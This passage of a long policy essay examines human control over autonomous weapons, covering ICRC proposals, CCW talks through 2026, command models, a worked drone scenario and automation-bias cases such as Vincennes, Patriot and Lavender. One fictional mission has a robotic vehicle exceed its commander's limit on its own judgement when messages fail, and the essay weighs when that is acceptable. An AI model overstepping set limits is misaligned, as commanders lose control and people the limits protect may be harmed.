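The ICRC (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of an attack. People could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects were present, and would have to supervise them and be able to step in and switch them off.

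The ban on autonomous weapons that target people rests largely on practical reasons. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is difficult to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not risk unlawful killings. The victims could include wounded or surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, criminals and armed groups.

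It would allow attacks only on objects that are *military by nature*, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to its normal route. A weapon that learned to attack the bus while it carried soldiers might later kill ordinary passengers.

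The table applies these proposals to weapons from earlier in the discussion.

| Weapon and target | Would the ICRC's proposals allow it? |
|---|---|
| Phalanx, against an incoming missile | Yes, if the crew supervises it and no civilians are in danger |
| Harpy, against a military radar | Only away from civilians, within limits of time and area, and with a way to supervise and stop it |
| The drones near Chasiv Yar, against anything in an area | No, because they would target people |
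| The drone in Zaporizhzhia, looking for a propane tank | No, because the tank is not military by nature |

The moral objection doesn't fully explain where the ICRC draws its line. A machine that attacks a tank also kills the crew, and nobody has decided about them individually. The line makes more sense as a way to reduce mistakes, since a tank is easier to identify than a combatant, and its status can't change the way a combatant's can when he puts down his rifle. Some mistakes would remain, because a tank's crew may be trying to surrender.

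The proposed rules would bar weapons that choose their own targets from attacking infantry and ordinary trucks, which are among the main targets in Ukraine. The ICRC cites the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons to show that states can prohibit a weapon before it spreads. But few armies depended on blinding lasers, and several are already developing autonomous weapons.

### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

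States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of governmental experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting the elements of a possible agreement.

In December 2025, the group's *Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the Americans' "judgement" with the campaigners' "control", and "context-appropriate" allows the requirement to vary. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the draft's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move bears on the dispute between the two schools about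 whether human control is a new duty or an old one.

The draft also stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines, and Stop Killer Robots welcomed this in *Box V* (2026). Such a rule prevents an officer from blaming the software, but it doesn't identify which person is responsible.

The experts negotiated the passages on the human role as a package, partly in private. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one September session, records that the chair removed a different paragraph because he had found no wording that every state would accept. Some states objected to "shall" because it sounds like treaty language, but "should" risked weakening states' existing duties.

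The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others also weakened it. The final version:

- leaves out references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which the ICRC had asked states to keep;
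- covers only the laws of war instead of all international law, so it omits the human rights rules that govern policing;
- no longer mentions ethical considerations, which were the clearest place for the moral objection.

States also interpret the remaining wording differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. The chair put on record that a weapon counts as autonomous if it chooses among a category of targets, but not if the attackers have picked out a particular enemy formation. This distinction is close to the one in the American directive.

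### The decision of November 2026

The treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report, and on 21 November they told the experts to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. They left open whether it will be legally binding. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) describes this as the start of rule-making after 13 years of discussion. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) emphasises the failure to authorise treaty negotiations.

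The main positions were these:

- **The United States** wanted voluntary norms. The Science Diplomat reports that it had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.
- **Russia** argues that existing law is enough. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that human control is important but that each state should choose its form, according to United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.
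- **China** said at the same meeting that it supports developing rules within the treaty, through a mandate that everyone can accept.
- **Britain** also wanted to continue within the treaty and keep the September consensus together.
- **Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama** led the call for a binding protocol.

Support for binding rules is broad. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, including 70 of the treaty's 128 parties. By November, Stop Killer Robots, using a looser test, counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

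Russia and Austria both say that people must control autonomous weapons, so the dispute is mostly about who decides how much control is enough. A binding protocol would let other states hold Russia to a common standard. Under the Russian proposal, each government would judge its own weapons.

The consensus rule will still apply when the draft is finished, so the United States or Russia could again block a binding text. Supporters could then negotiate one elsewhere, as other groups of states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

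## Can an officer command a weapon that nobody controls from moment to moment?

The experts who must now draft an international instrument will have to decide whether an officer can be in control of a weapon that is out of contact. Armies want autonomous weapons for their speed and independence, which a weapon loses if someone has to watch it throughout its flight. But if nobody watches it, it is hard to see how the officer who launched it still commands what it does.

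In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) want a person to evaluate and approve every attack, and supervisors in constant contact with the weapon who can stop it immediately. They admit that this makes the weapon slower, but argue that people need the time to judge the risk to civilians, which no algorithm can yet do. Under their rule, a weapon that loses contact with its supervisors can't attack.

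Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, thinks that requiring a person to approve every attack has already failed as a form of control. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), he writes that such approval requires a working communications link, enough time and spare attention, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. In his view, an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds is only signing off on the machine's judgement. He also quotes a British minister who insisted that there "must be a human in the loop" and that it must be possible to remove the human "when required".

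Several proposals aim to keep an officer in command of a weapon without constant control. In all of them, the officer makes some decisions before launch, but they differ in how much they leave to the machine after that.

### The machine as a subordinate

Hepworth and colleagues propose extending mission command to machines. They argue that control and autonomy conflict even among people, since a commander who supervises a junior officer's every move hasn't delegated anything. In their model of meaningful human command, the commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and the machine works out how to achieve it. The machine could even divide the task and pass parts to other machines.

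Whether this works depends on how well a machine can do what mission command expects of a subordinate. Robert Bunker, a security scholar, assessed this in a 2020 paper for AUSA, the Association of the United States Army. Hepworth and colleagues set his verdicts beside their own:

| Principle | What it requires | Can a machine meet it? Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
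| Mutual trust | Commander and subordinate have confidence in each other | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Both see the problem and its risks in the same way | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | The subordinate acts on the purpose of the operation | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | Orders state the result and leave the method open | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | The subordinate adapts, but stays within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
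| Risk acceptance | The subordinate weighs risks and acts despite them | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | The subordinate can do the job | Yes | Not reassessed |

In both assessments, machines fail on mutual trust. A commander can become confident that a machine will do its job, but the machine can't trust the commander in return. Hepworth and colleagues think one-way confidence may be enough if the machine is reliable and people keep overseeing it.

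Hepworth and colleagues changed four mixed verdicts to a yes, citing recent advances in AI and a fictional mission in which the machine does everything well. The fictional mission can illustrate the idea, but it can't show that a real machine would pass. The new verdict on shared understanding is especially doubtful because, as they note, researchers have measured how well people understand machines, but nobody has measured, or even defined, how well machines understand people.

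The yes for risk acceptance means only that a machine can calculate a risk and proceed. The machine has nothing to lose, and the risk falls on the commander, the troops nearby and any civilians.

### The vehicle that exceeded its limit

The fictional mission begins when a loitering munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious. Enemy air defences make a helicopter rescue too dangerous, so the commander decides to send the soldier to a field hospital in an unarmed robotic vehicle.

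The vehicle offers three routes. One is fast but exposed, one runs partly under trees, and one is well hidden but steep and slow. The commander picks the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If changing route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway because the soldier could die if it waited. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

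Most people would want the vehicle to do this. The 5% limit was only a means of getting the soldier to surgery quickly and safely, so exceeding it served the purpose of the order. But many limits on a weapon protect people outside the mission. If a drone can't find its target inside the permitted area, searching the next village might also serve the commander's purpose, but it might kill the people the limit was meant to protect.

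The American directive doesn't allow a weapon this freedom. According to *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, a weapon that can't finish within its limits and gets no new instructions must return to base or destroy itself, whatever the commander's broader intent. Deveraux notes that this puts an extra burden on units with poor communications, the units most likely to need autonomous weapons.

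An order to an armed machine would have to specify which limits the machine may relax and which it may never relax. A human subordinate can usually tell the difference without being told.

### Advance control directives

The Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, but meant something different by it. Devitt based the idea on the advance care directive, a document in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. In an *advance control directive*, a commander decides beforehand what a machine may do when nobody can supervise it.

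Devitt wants to solve a problem of timing. A cyber defence may act too fast for people to follow. An underwater drone may do so little for weeks that its operators stop paying attention. A swarm may do too many things at once. In all these cases, people can make careful decisions only at another time and at another speed. Devitt's process works roughly like this:

1. The commander, lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience build a simulation of the mission, using what they know about both sides' forces, the terrain and the likely weather.
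2. They run it at a speed people can follow, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones.
3. They decide what the machine may do in each situation and what should trigger each action.
4. The commander signs a directive that records these decisions, along with the permitted types of mission, the legal obligations, the risks the commander will accept and who is responsible for what.
5. During the mission, the machine compares its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the authorised actions.
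6. When contact resumes, it sends back a record of what it did, which the planners use to improve the next directive.

Devitt argues that a commander who saw only some of the relevant facts can't bear full moral responsibility for the directive they signed, just as a patient who received misleading information hasn't really consented.

But Devitt cites evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and the document doesn't fit what happens. War is no more predictable. Devitt answers that armies can restrict a machine to a few functions for which planning is feasible, and that the machine won't change its mind about the agreement. The comparison is also weaker because a commander, unlike a patient, signs for other people's lives.

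Advance control directives also fit mission command less well than the shared name suggests. Devitt expects orders to machines to be more analytical than orders to people, with many more options and authorised decision paths. That is closer to prescriptive command, whose dangers Devitt illustrates with Goose Green in the Falklands War of 1982, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. People there could abandon the plan, but a machine that meets a situation its directive doesn't cover needs a safe default, such as holding fire.

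### Limits on a map

Carey's proposal needs less foresight about events because it relies mainly on place and time. Testers would first rate each weapon on each of its programs, which specify what targets it may attack, under what rules and with how much autonomy. Choosing a program would be similar to what warship crews already do when they select an operating mode for the Aegis air-defence system instead of approving every shot.

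Commanders would then divide the battlefield into cells on a map and classify each by risk. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated weapon could choose its own targets during a set period. In a cell with a hospital, only a higher-rated weapon could do so, and any other would need direct human control. The drone would carry the map and change programs as it crossed each boundary. When the period ended, it would switch to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded new permission.

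A drone can follow such limits without a link, because it can estimate its position from its own movements and tell the time from its own clock. The position estimate gets worse the longer the drone flies without outside signals, but engineers can work out by how much. If the estimate could be off by 300 metres, the drone shouldn't have permission to attack within 300 metres of a village.

Armies have long controlled fire by place and time. They mark no-fire areas and open and close "kill boxes", areas in which aircraft may attack with fewer approvals. Carey's system would also record who set each boundary, when they set it and when it expired. After a mistake, investigators could ask whether the commander had classified the cell correctly and whether the weapon deserved its rating.

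Carey accepts that the hard part is keeping the map accurate as the battle moves. He expects AI to help draw it, which could reintroduce automation bias at the planning stage. A more basic weakness is that a drone without a communications link can't update its map. If people walk into a low-risk cell, the map will still show it as low-risk.

### The War College framework and the SIPRI-ICRC limits

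Deveraux wants the Pentagon to stop concentrating on the last moments of a strike. People design a weapon, give it a mission, and choose when and where to use it, so in his view a human is always in the loop. He proposes rules on four subjects:

- People who plan for or operate autonomous weapons would need special training and a formal qualification.
- Each weapon would have a level of command that may release it. A division or joint task force might control the most controversial weapons, which operate deep in enemy territory, and a brigade or battalion the others.
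- Staff would work through a checklist that covers flight paths, attack areas, types of target and how long the weapon may go without human contact.
- Units would report and investigate mistakes, perhaps through a shared database like the one for aviation accidents.

Deveraux argues that if a trained and certified staff plans a lawful attack, that planning should count as the "appropriate" human judgement that American policy requires. This would give officers a clearer standard. The policy may soon change. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year.

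His sample missions show how much depends on the checklist. In one, drones look for enemy headquarters by searching for tents that give off strong radio signals, but a field hospital or an aid agency's camp may match that description. In another, drones over a supply route attack any group of three or more vehicles, which could include a convoy of refugees. Saying that a human is always in the loop doesn't help with either problem, because that is true of every weapon, including a badly planned one.

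*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), starts from the fact that the person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where. To compensate, the report proposes combining limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision, much like those in the ICRC's proposed rules. The measures include a fail-safe that makes the weapon stop or return, and warnings, barriers or exclusion zones that keep civilians out.

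If one kind of limit is weak, the others must be stronger. An officer who expects jamming can't rely on supervision, so the weapon needs a narrower list of targets and a fail-safe. Supervision might be unnecessary in a few cases where the targets are objects such as tanks, if the other limits make it certain enough that no protected people are at risk. Boulanin and colleagues think some live human involvement is likely to be necessary in all circumstances when the targets are people, because a soldier can surrender at any moment.

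They disagree with Deveraux mainly about timing. They accept that people make important decisions during design and planning, but insist that these decisions can't replace controls at the point of use, where the user judges a specific attack. A trained staff and a completed checklist would therefore not be enough if the limits didn't suit the place and time of the attack.

None of these designs comes with trial results. Devitt and Carey describe procedures, Deveraux invents future missions, and Boulanin and colleagues tested their proposed limits in a workshop on fictional scenarios. For now, the best way to compare the designs is to apply them to the same problem.

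### One mission, worked through

Suppose enemy rocket launchers are firing on a town from woods 30 kilometres behind the front. A colonel has ten drones that can recognise the launchers and attack them without help. The nearest village is three kilometres from the woods, and the colonel expects jamming.

Testers have already measured how well the drones recognise launchers at night and how far they drift off course. Before launch, the colonel's staff and a lawyer simulate the mission, as Devitt suggests, and write down what a drone should do if it finds a launcher alone, beside a house or under a net. As Carey suggests, they allow attacks in the woods from 2:00 to 3:00 and forbid them in the village, with a margin for drift. Because the target is so far behind enemy lines, Deveraux's rules might require approval from the division. At 1:30 a reconnaissance flight finds no civilians in the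 woods, and the colonel gives the order.

For the first ten minutes of the flight, an operator can watch the drones and call them back. At 2:10, jamming cuts their links to the operator. After that, nobody can control the drones, which follow the limits programmed into them.

At 2:25 a family from the village drives into the woods to hide and parks 40 metres from a launcher. The colonel sees the car on video from a high-flying aircraft but cannot relay this to the drones. At 2:35 one drone finds the launcher. The table shows what would probably happen under each design.

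| Design | What happens at 2:35 |
|---|---|
| Annett and Giordano's immediate approval | The drone doesn't attack, because nobody can approve it |
| Meaningful human command | It depends on whether the drone detects the car and can infer that the colonel would want it to wait |
| Advance control directive | The drone follows the instruction for a launcher with a civilian car nearby, if the planners wrote one |
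| Carey's map | The drone attacks if its program has no rule about the car, because its map still shows a low-risk cell until 3:00 |
| War College framework | The drone attacks unless the checklist led the staff to add a rule about civilian vehicles |
| SIPRI-ICRC limits | The colonel probably shouldn't have allowed an unsupervised search this long so near a village |

The laws of war require an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The colonel may now know that the harm would be excessive and be unable to stop the attack. A defence lawyer could argue that the law demands only what is feasible. A prosecutor could answer that the jamming was foreseeable and that the colonel chose a weapon nobody could recall. Boulanin and colleagues treat an attack as beginning when someone activates the weapon, so the judgement the colonel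 makes then has to remain valid for the whole hour.

A shorter search would reduce the risk but give the drones less time to find the launchers. If civilians entered the woods at random, on average once every 20 hours, the chance of at least one arrival would be about 5% in an hour and about 1% in 15 minutes.

The staff could also tell the drones to hold fire whenever they detect people near a target. But launchers have crews, and the software may be unable to tell a soldier from a farmer at night, in which case the rule would protect almost every launcher. A rule to hold fire near civilian cars would work better, but only until the enemy started parking cars beside launchers.

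Any such rule also replaces a judgement that the law leaves to people. The law allows some attacks that might harm civilians, but forbids those in which the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Boulanin and colleagues argue that nobody can reduce that comparison to numbers. The simplest safe instruction is stricter than the law, because it bars the drone from attacking the launcher if it detects any sign of civilians. As a result, some launchers will survive and fire on the town again.

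The drone destroyed itself in the attack, and if its link never came back, it sent no record. Investigators can still find out who opened the woods to attack, what they knew at 1:30 and who approved the plan. They might conclude that everyone followed the procedure and the family still died. The designs can make it much clearer who was responsible without having given anyone control of the drone when it attacked.

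### How far is a weapon like a subordinate?

If the colonel had sent a patrol instead of drones, its lieutenant could have seen the car and waited. Three differences between the lieutenant and a drone matter for meaningful human command.

The lieutenant understands the purpose of the mission, and so would see that there was no longer a reason to attack if the enemy abandoned a launcher or the two sides agreed a ceasefire. Hepworth and colleagues answer that a machine needs only a working model of the goals and limits. Such a model may be enough for choosing a route around a fallen tree. Their answer is much less convincing for events that nobody included in the model, and those events are why commanders give subordinates an intent instead of a script.

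The lieutenant can also refuse an unlawful order. At My Lai in 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and Vietnamese villagers and told his crew to shoot the Americans if they went on killing. Programmers can also block a drone from carrying out some orders, for example by loading a list of hospitals it must never attack. Such a block might be more reliable than a frightened soldier, since most of the soldiers at My Lai obeyed. But the same chain of command that gives the unlawful order may be able to change the list, whereas it can't remove a soldier's moral objections.

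Finally, a court can punish the lieutenant, and the prospect of punishment gives people a reason to be careful. The lieutenant and the colonel also share responsibility. The lieutenant answers for firing on the car, and the colonel for the orders and supervision. A drone can't take any share, so the colonel and the people who built and approved the weapon bear all of it. A commander therefore needs to set tighter limits for a machine than for an equally skilled person.

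Hepworth and colleagues propose holding the whole unit partly accountable, through team-based controls and established military rules. But a court can't imprison a unit, and the Australian doctrine they rely on makes an individual commander accountable. Shared controls may prevent mistakes, but it should remain clear who is accountable for any that occur.

Calling a machine a subordinate could also encourage misplaced trust. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its software. The soldiers start to treat it like a military dog that has bonded with its handler.

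Machines have one advantage over a lieutenant in this comparison. Testers can put the same software through a million simulated missions before anyone relies on it, although the results are useful only if the simulations resemble the war.

### "Autonomous control is human control"

Some defenders of autonomous weapons think it is a mistake to compare the weapon to a subordinate. A guest post on the ICRC's law blog, which doesn't represent the organisation's position, makes Heller's point that the machine decides nothing and only carries out rules that people gave it. The post concludes that the software is itself a form of human control, which people exercise before the attack rather than during it.

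The Hoover Institution similarly argues for looking at a weapon's whole life. People have the most control while they decide whether to build it and what it should do, and the least once it is in use. After an air crash, investigators look for crew errors, but also trace faulty parts and poor training back to whoever was responsible. Investigators could do the same for an autonomous weapon.

This reply addresses the worry that nobody made a decision. It also means the machine doesn't need to understand, trust or obey, because nobody expects an artillery shell to. But it weakens the case for meaningful human command. If the weapon is only a tool, the rules for artillery fire are a better model than the rules for leading lieutenants.

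The reply has two weak points. The first concerns machines that keep learning after their programmers have finished with them. When a reader of the post asked how programmers could control this, the author answered that developers would have to restrict what a machine could learn and test it in advance, but conceded that some questions about learning weapons remained open. The second is that control is split between the programmer and the colonel. A programmer who wrote a rule for recognising launchers years earlier knew nothing about these woods or this family. Only the colonel could judge whether the rule was safe to use there that night.

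An officer can command a weapon that nobody is steering if what the officer knew at launch is likely to stay true until the weapon stops. A torpedo mine in deep water can meet that condition for months, because no civilians live there. A drone searching for tanks in an empty desert might meet it for an hour. Near a village, the condition may hold for only a few minutes, and a detailed order can't extend that time.

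## How can people lose the decision while keeping the title of commander?

An officer who sends a drone out of radio range can at least decide beforehand what it may attack. Another officer may have a working link, a screen full of information and the formal power to refuse, yet decide very little, because the choice has effectively been made before it reaches the screen. Commanders had this experience long before computers, when other commanders took decisions away from them.

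### Earlier technology moved decisions between people

In 1855, during the Crimean War, the French emperor Napoleon III used a newly laid telegraph cable to send orders to General François Canrobert, his commander outside Sevastopol. One order led Canrobert to recall French ships already on their way to attack the port of Kerch. Canrobert kept his title until he resigned less than a month later, but Napoleon had been making some of the general's decisions from more than 2,000 kilometres away.

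The telegraph let leaders make decisions from a distance, but only as far as the wires reached. According to HistoryNet, it let Ulysses S. Grant coordinate several Union armies late in the American Civil War, but armies had no good way to control troops during a battle until tactical radios arrived more than half a century later. The military historian Robert Citino says the fixed wires made it nearly impossible to control an army on the move.

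Radio removed that limit and moved decisions both up and down the chain of command. German tank commanders in 1940 used it to react to what they saw. But in November 1942, Hitler used it to order Erwin Rommel, who was retreating from El Alamein, to stand and fight, and Rommel lost about a day that he badly needed.

In *Command in war*, the historian Martin van Creveld studies command from ancient Greece to Vietnam and finds that each new technology brought commanders new limitations as well as new possibilities. His best-known example is the helicopter in Vietnam. A captain in a firefight might have his battalion commander circling overhead, the brigade commander above him and the division commander higher still. Each could radio the captain for an explanation. The captain was the only one who could see the fighting up close, but he had to give much of his attention to reporting it. Van Creveld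 concludes that the most successful armies gave junior commanders considerable freedom and didn't try to control everything from the top.

Computer networks further extended senior officers' reach. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) warn that a commander who can see and speak to almost every unit may start acting like a chess player instead of a coach. Political leaders could do the same from their capitals.

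Moving a decision upwards isn't always a mistake. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, point out that the Macedonian phalanx worked only because nobody inside it made independent decisions. They think the person who best understands the situation should decide, as long as the decision arrives in time to matter. That person may be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away.

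In all these cases, someone else made the decision and could answer for it. When software in effect makes the decision, an officer who didn't make it is still responsible.

### Three ways a machine comes to decide

The simplest way for people to lose the decision is to have too little time to make it. If a system reports an incoming missile and the crew has ten seconds to respond, they can agree or hesitate, but they don't have time to investigate the report.

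A machine can also produce more recommendations than people can check. Suppose software recommends 600 targets a day, and two reviewers work eight hours each. If they split the targets and never take a break, they have 96 seconds for each one.

| Recommendations a day | Time for each, with two reviewers |
|---|---|
| 60 | 16 minutes |
| 600 | 96 seconds |
| 6,000 | 9.6 seconds |

If a proper check takes ten minutes, two people working eight hours each can check 96 recommendations a day, and an army would need 13 people to check all 600. If half the recommendations arrive within two hours, two reviewers have 48 seconds for each.

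Better software may not solve the problem, because people check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors from insufficient checking when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

In a hypothetical example, suppose that 90% of the 600 recommendations are right and the reviewers catch 80% of the 60 mistakes, so 12 get through. The software then improves until 98% are right. The reviewers relax and catch only a quarter of the 12 mistakes, so nine get through. The software makes 80% fewer mistakes than before, but only 25% fewer get past the reviewers.

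Third, commanders can lose the decision when software filters the options before anyone sees them. The software might consider 40 possible targets and show the commander three. The commander can study those three carefully without discovering that a better one was among the other 37. Annett and Giordano write in *Losing the Loop* (2026) that early systems for handling intelligence have already narrowed people's choices in this way, but they give no data.

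Human staffs also filter what reaches their commander. A commander can ask them what they left out, or use what van Creveld calls a "directed telescope", a trusted officer or other means of looking directly at part of the army instead of waiting for reports. Simonetti and Tripodi note the warning that this can damage subordinates' trust in their commander. A commander can regularly examine a sample of what software discarded without that risk. Hiring more reviewers would help if there were too many recommendations to check, but not if the software removed options before any reviewer saw them.

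### USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Two well-investigated disasters show people making opposite mistakes with automated air defences.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship fired on it about seven minutes later. Crew members believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them, but the ship's Aegis recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending the kind of transponder code that civilian aircraft use.

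The navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. They thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort what they read. One operator had also linked the airliner to a military code, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

Aegis supplied correct data about the civilian airliner, but military aircraft can use the same kind of transponder code, so the crew still had to work out what the data meant. The large screens made this harder because they didn't show altitude, which the investigators recommended changing. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and that the crew rejected this, which makes the identification sound clearer than it was.

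During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. On 23 March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes. The Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms, and the battery was short of communications equipment, which made it harder for the crew to check with anyone else.

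In 2005, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance and criticised how the army used it. The system ran largely automatically, and crews had learned to trust it. That suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. Even if the software had tracked every sortie and misclassified just one in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms.

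*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) likewise describes how human and machine failures combined: the army's habit of using the automatic settings made a software error more dangerous.

A quick independent check might have saved both the airliner and the Tornado, such as asking a second person to read out the altitude again or asking another unit whether it could see a missile. Simply telling crews to trust or distrust the machine would not have saved both, because trusting it might have saved the airliner, while distrusting it might have saved the Tornado.

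*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the army's use of Patriot with the navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that an organisation's training and procedures can lead people to trust automated systems too much, and that efforts to prevent this can work but may still fail when people are under stress.

People can also make the same kind of mistake without automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was near, so Ramos gave permission to fire. The shots hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and took responsibility for it.

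He thinks that AI might have helped by spotting contradictions in the reports, but that people should keep the decision to kill in close combat because machines can't judge intentions and context. He had twenty hours of experience of that battle and still got it wrong, so his own case doesn't show that people judge better. But when a person has really made the decision, as he did, the army has somebody who can explain it.

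### Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

The most disputed case is Israel's use of AI to find targets in Gaza after October 2023. Israel used at least two systems. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender deals with people.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that its new system had produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. If his figures are right, the daily rate rose more than 700-fold, and the army would have needed far more reviewers to keep checking each target as carefully as before.

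In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of Lavender in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the target was a man. The army reportedly knew that about 10% of the people Lavender marked had been marked wrongly.

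At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about 26 eight-hour days. A 10% error rate would mean that roughly 3,700 people were listed wrongly. Being listed didn't necessarily lead to an attack, so this isn't an estimate of how many people Israel killed by mistake.

The Israeli army denied the central claim. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence from different sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and check that an attack would comply with the law and the army's own rules.

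Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation to argue that the results reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required, not a failure to check the software. Nobody has published the army's records of how long the reviews took, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

Who is to blame depends on how the army used the software. If officers approved names in 20 seconds, the software made most of the decisions. If commanders set the certainty threshold for naming someone, they made one decision that affected thousands of people. That is a kind of human control, though none of those commanders had to consider a particular person. The army might also have done both, with senior officers setting a low threshold and junior officers approving the names it produced.

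### Maven in the Iran war

The best-documented use of AI targeting in the 2026 war against Iran is that of the American Maven Smart System. It combines information from many sources and uses software to find likely targets in images. Kahn and colleagues, who rely on a journalist's account, write that US Central Command used it extensively to get information to senior commanders. Work that once took hours or days reportedly took minutes.

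Before the war, the army's 18th Airborne Corps had tried Maven with a targeting team of 20, which reportedly performed as well as a unit of more than 2,000 people had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the two handled similar numbers of targets, each member of the new team was responsible for about 100 times as many. Even if Maven saved them that much work, they may not have had enough time to notice its mistakes.

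The 13,000 targets struck in the war's first month work out to about one every three minutes. That rate doesn't show how long commanders spent on each target, because many people worked at the same time, two countries shared the work, and planners had probably studied some of the targets for years.

In this account, commanders still made the final decisions, and Maven saved time by collecting and sorting information. To judge whether they also decided in substance, one would need to know how many recommendations they rejected, how long they took to decide and what Maven left out. The Pentagon has not published this information.

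### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. The Vincennes and Patriot cases resemble these two mistakes, but an accident investigation can't show how common either is.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shapes of the wings and tail, whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as fully tested.

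People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most.

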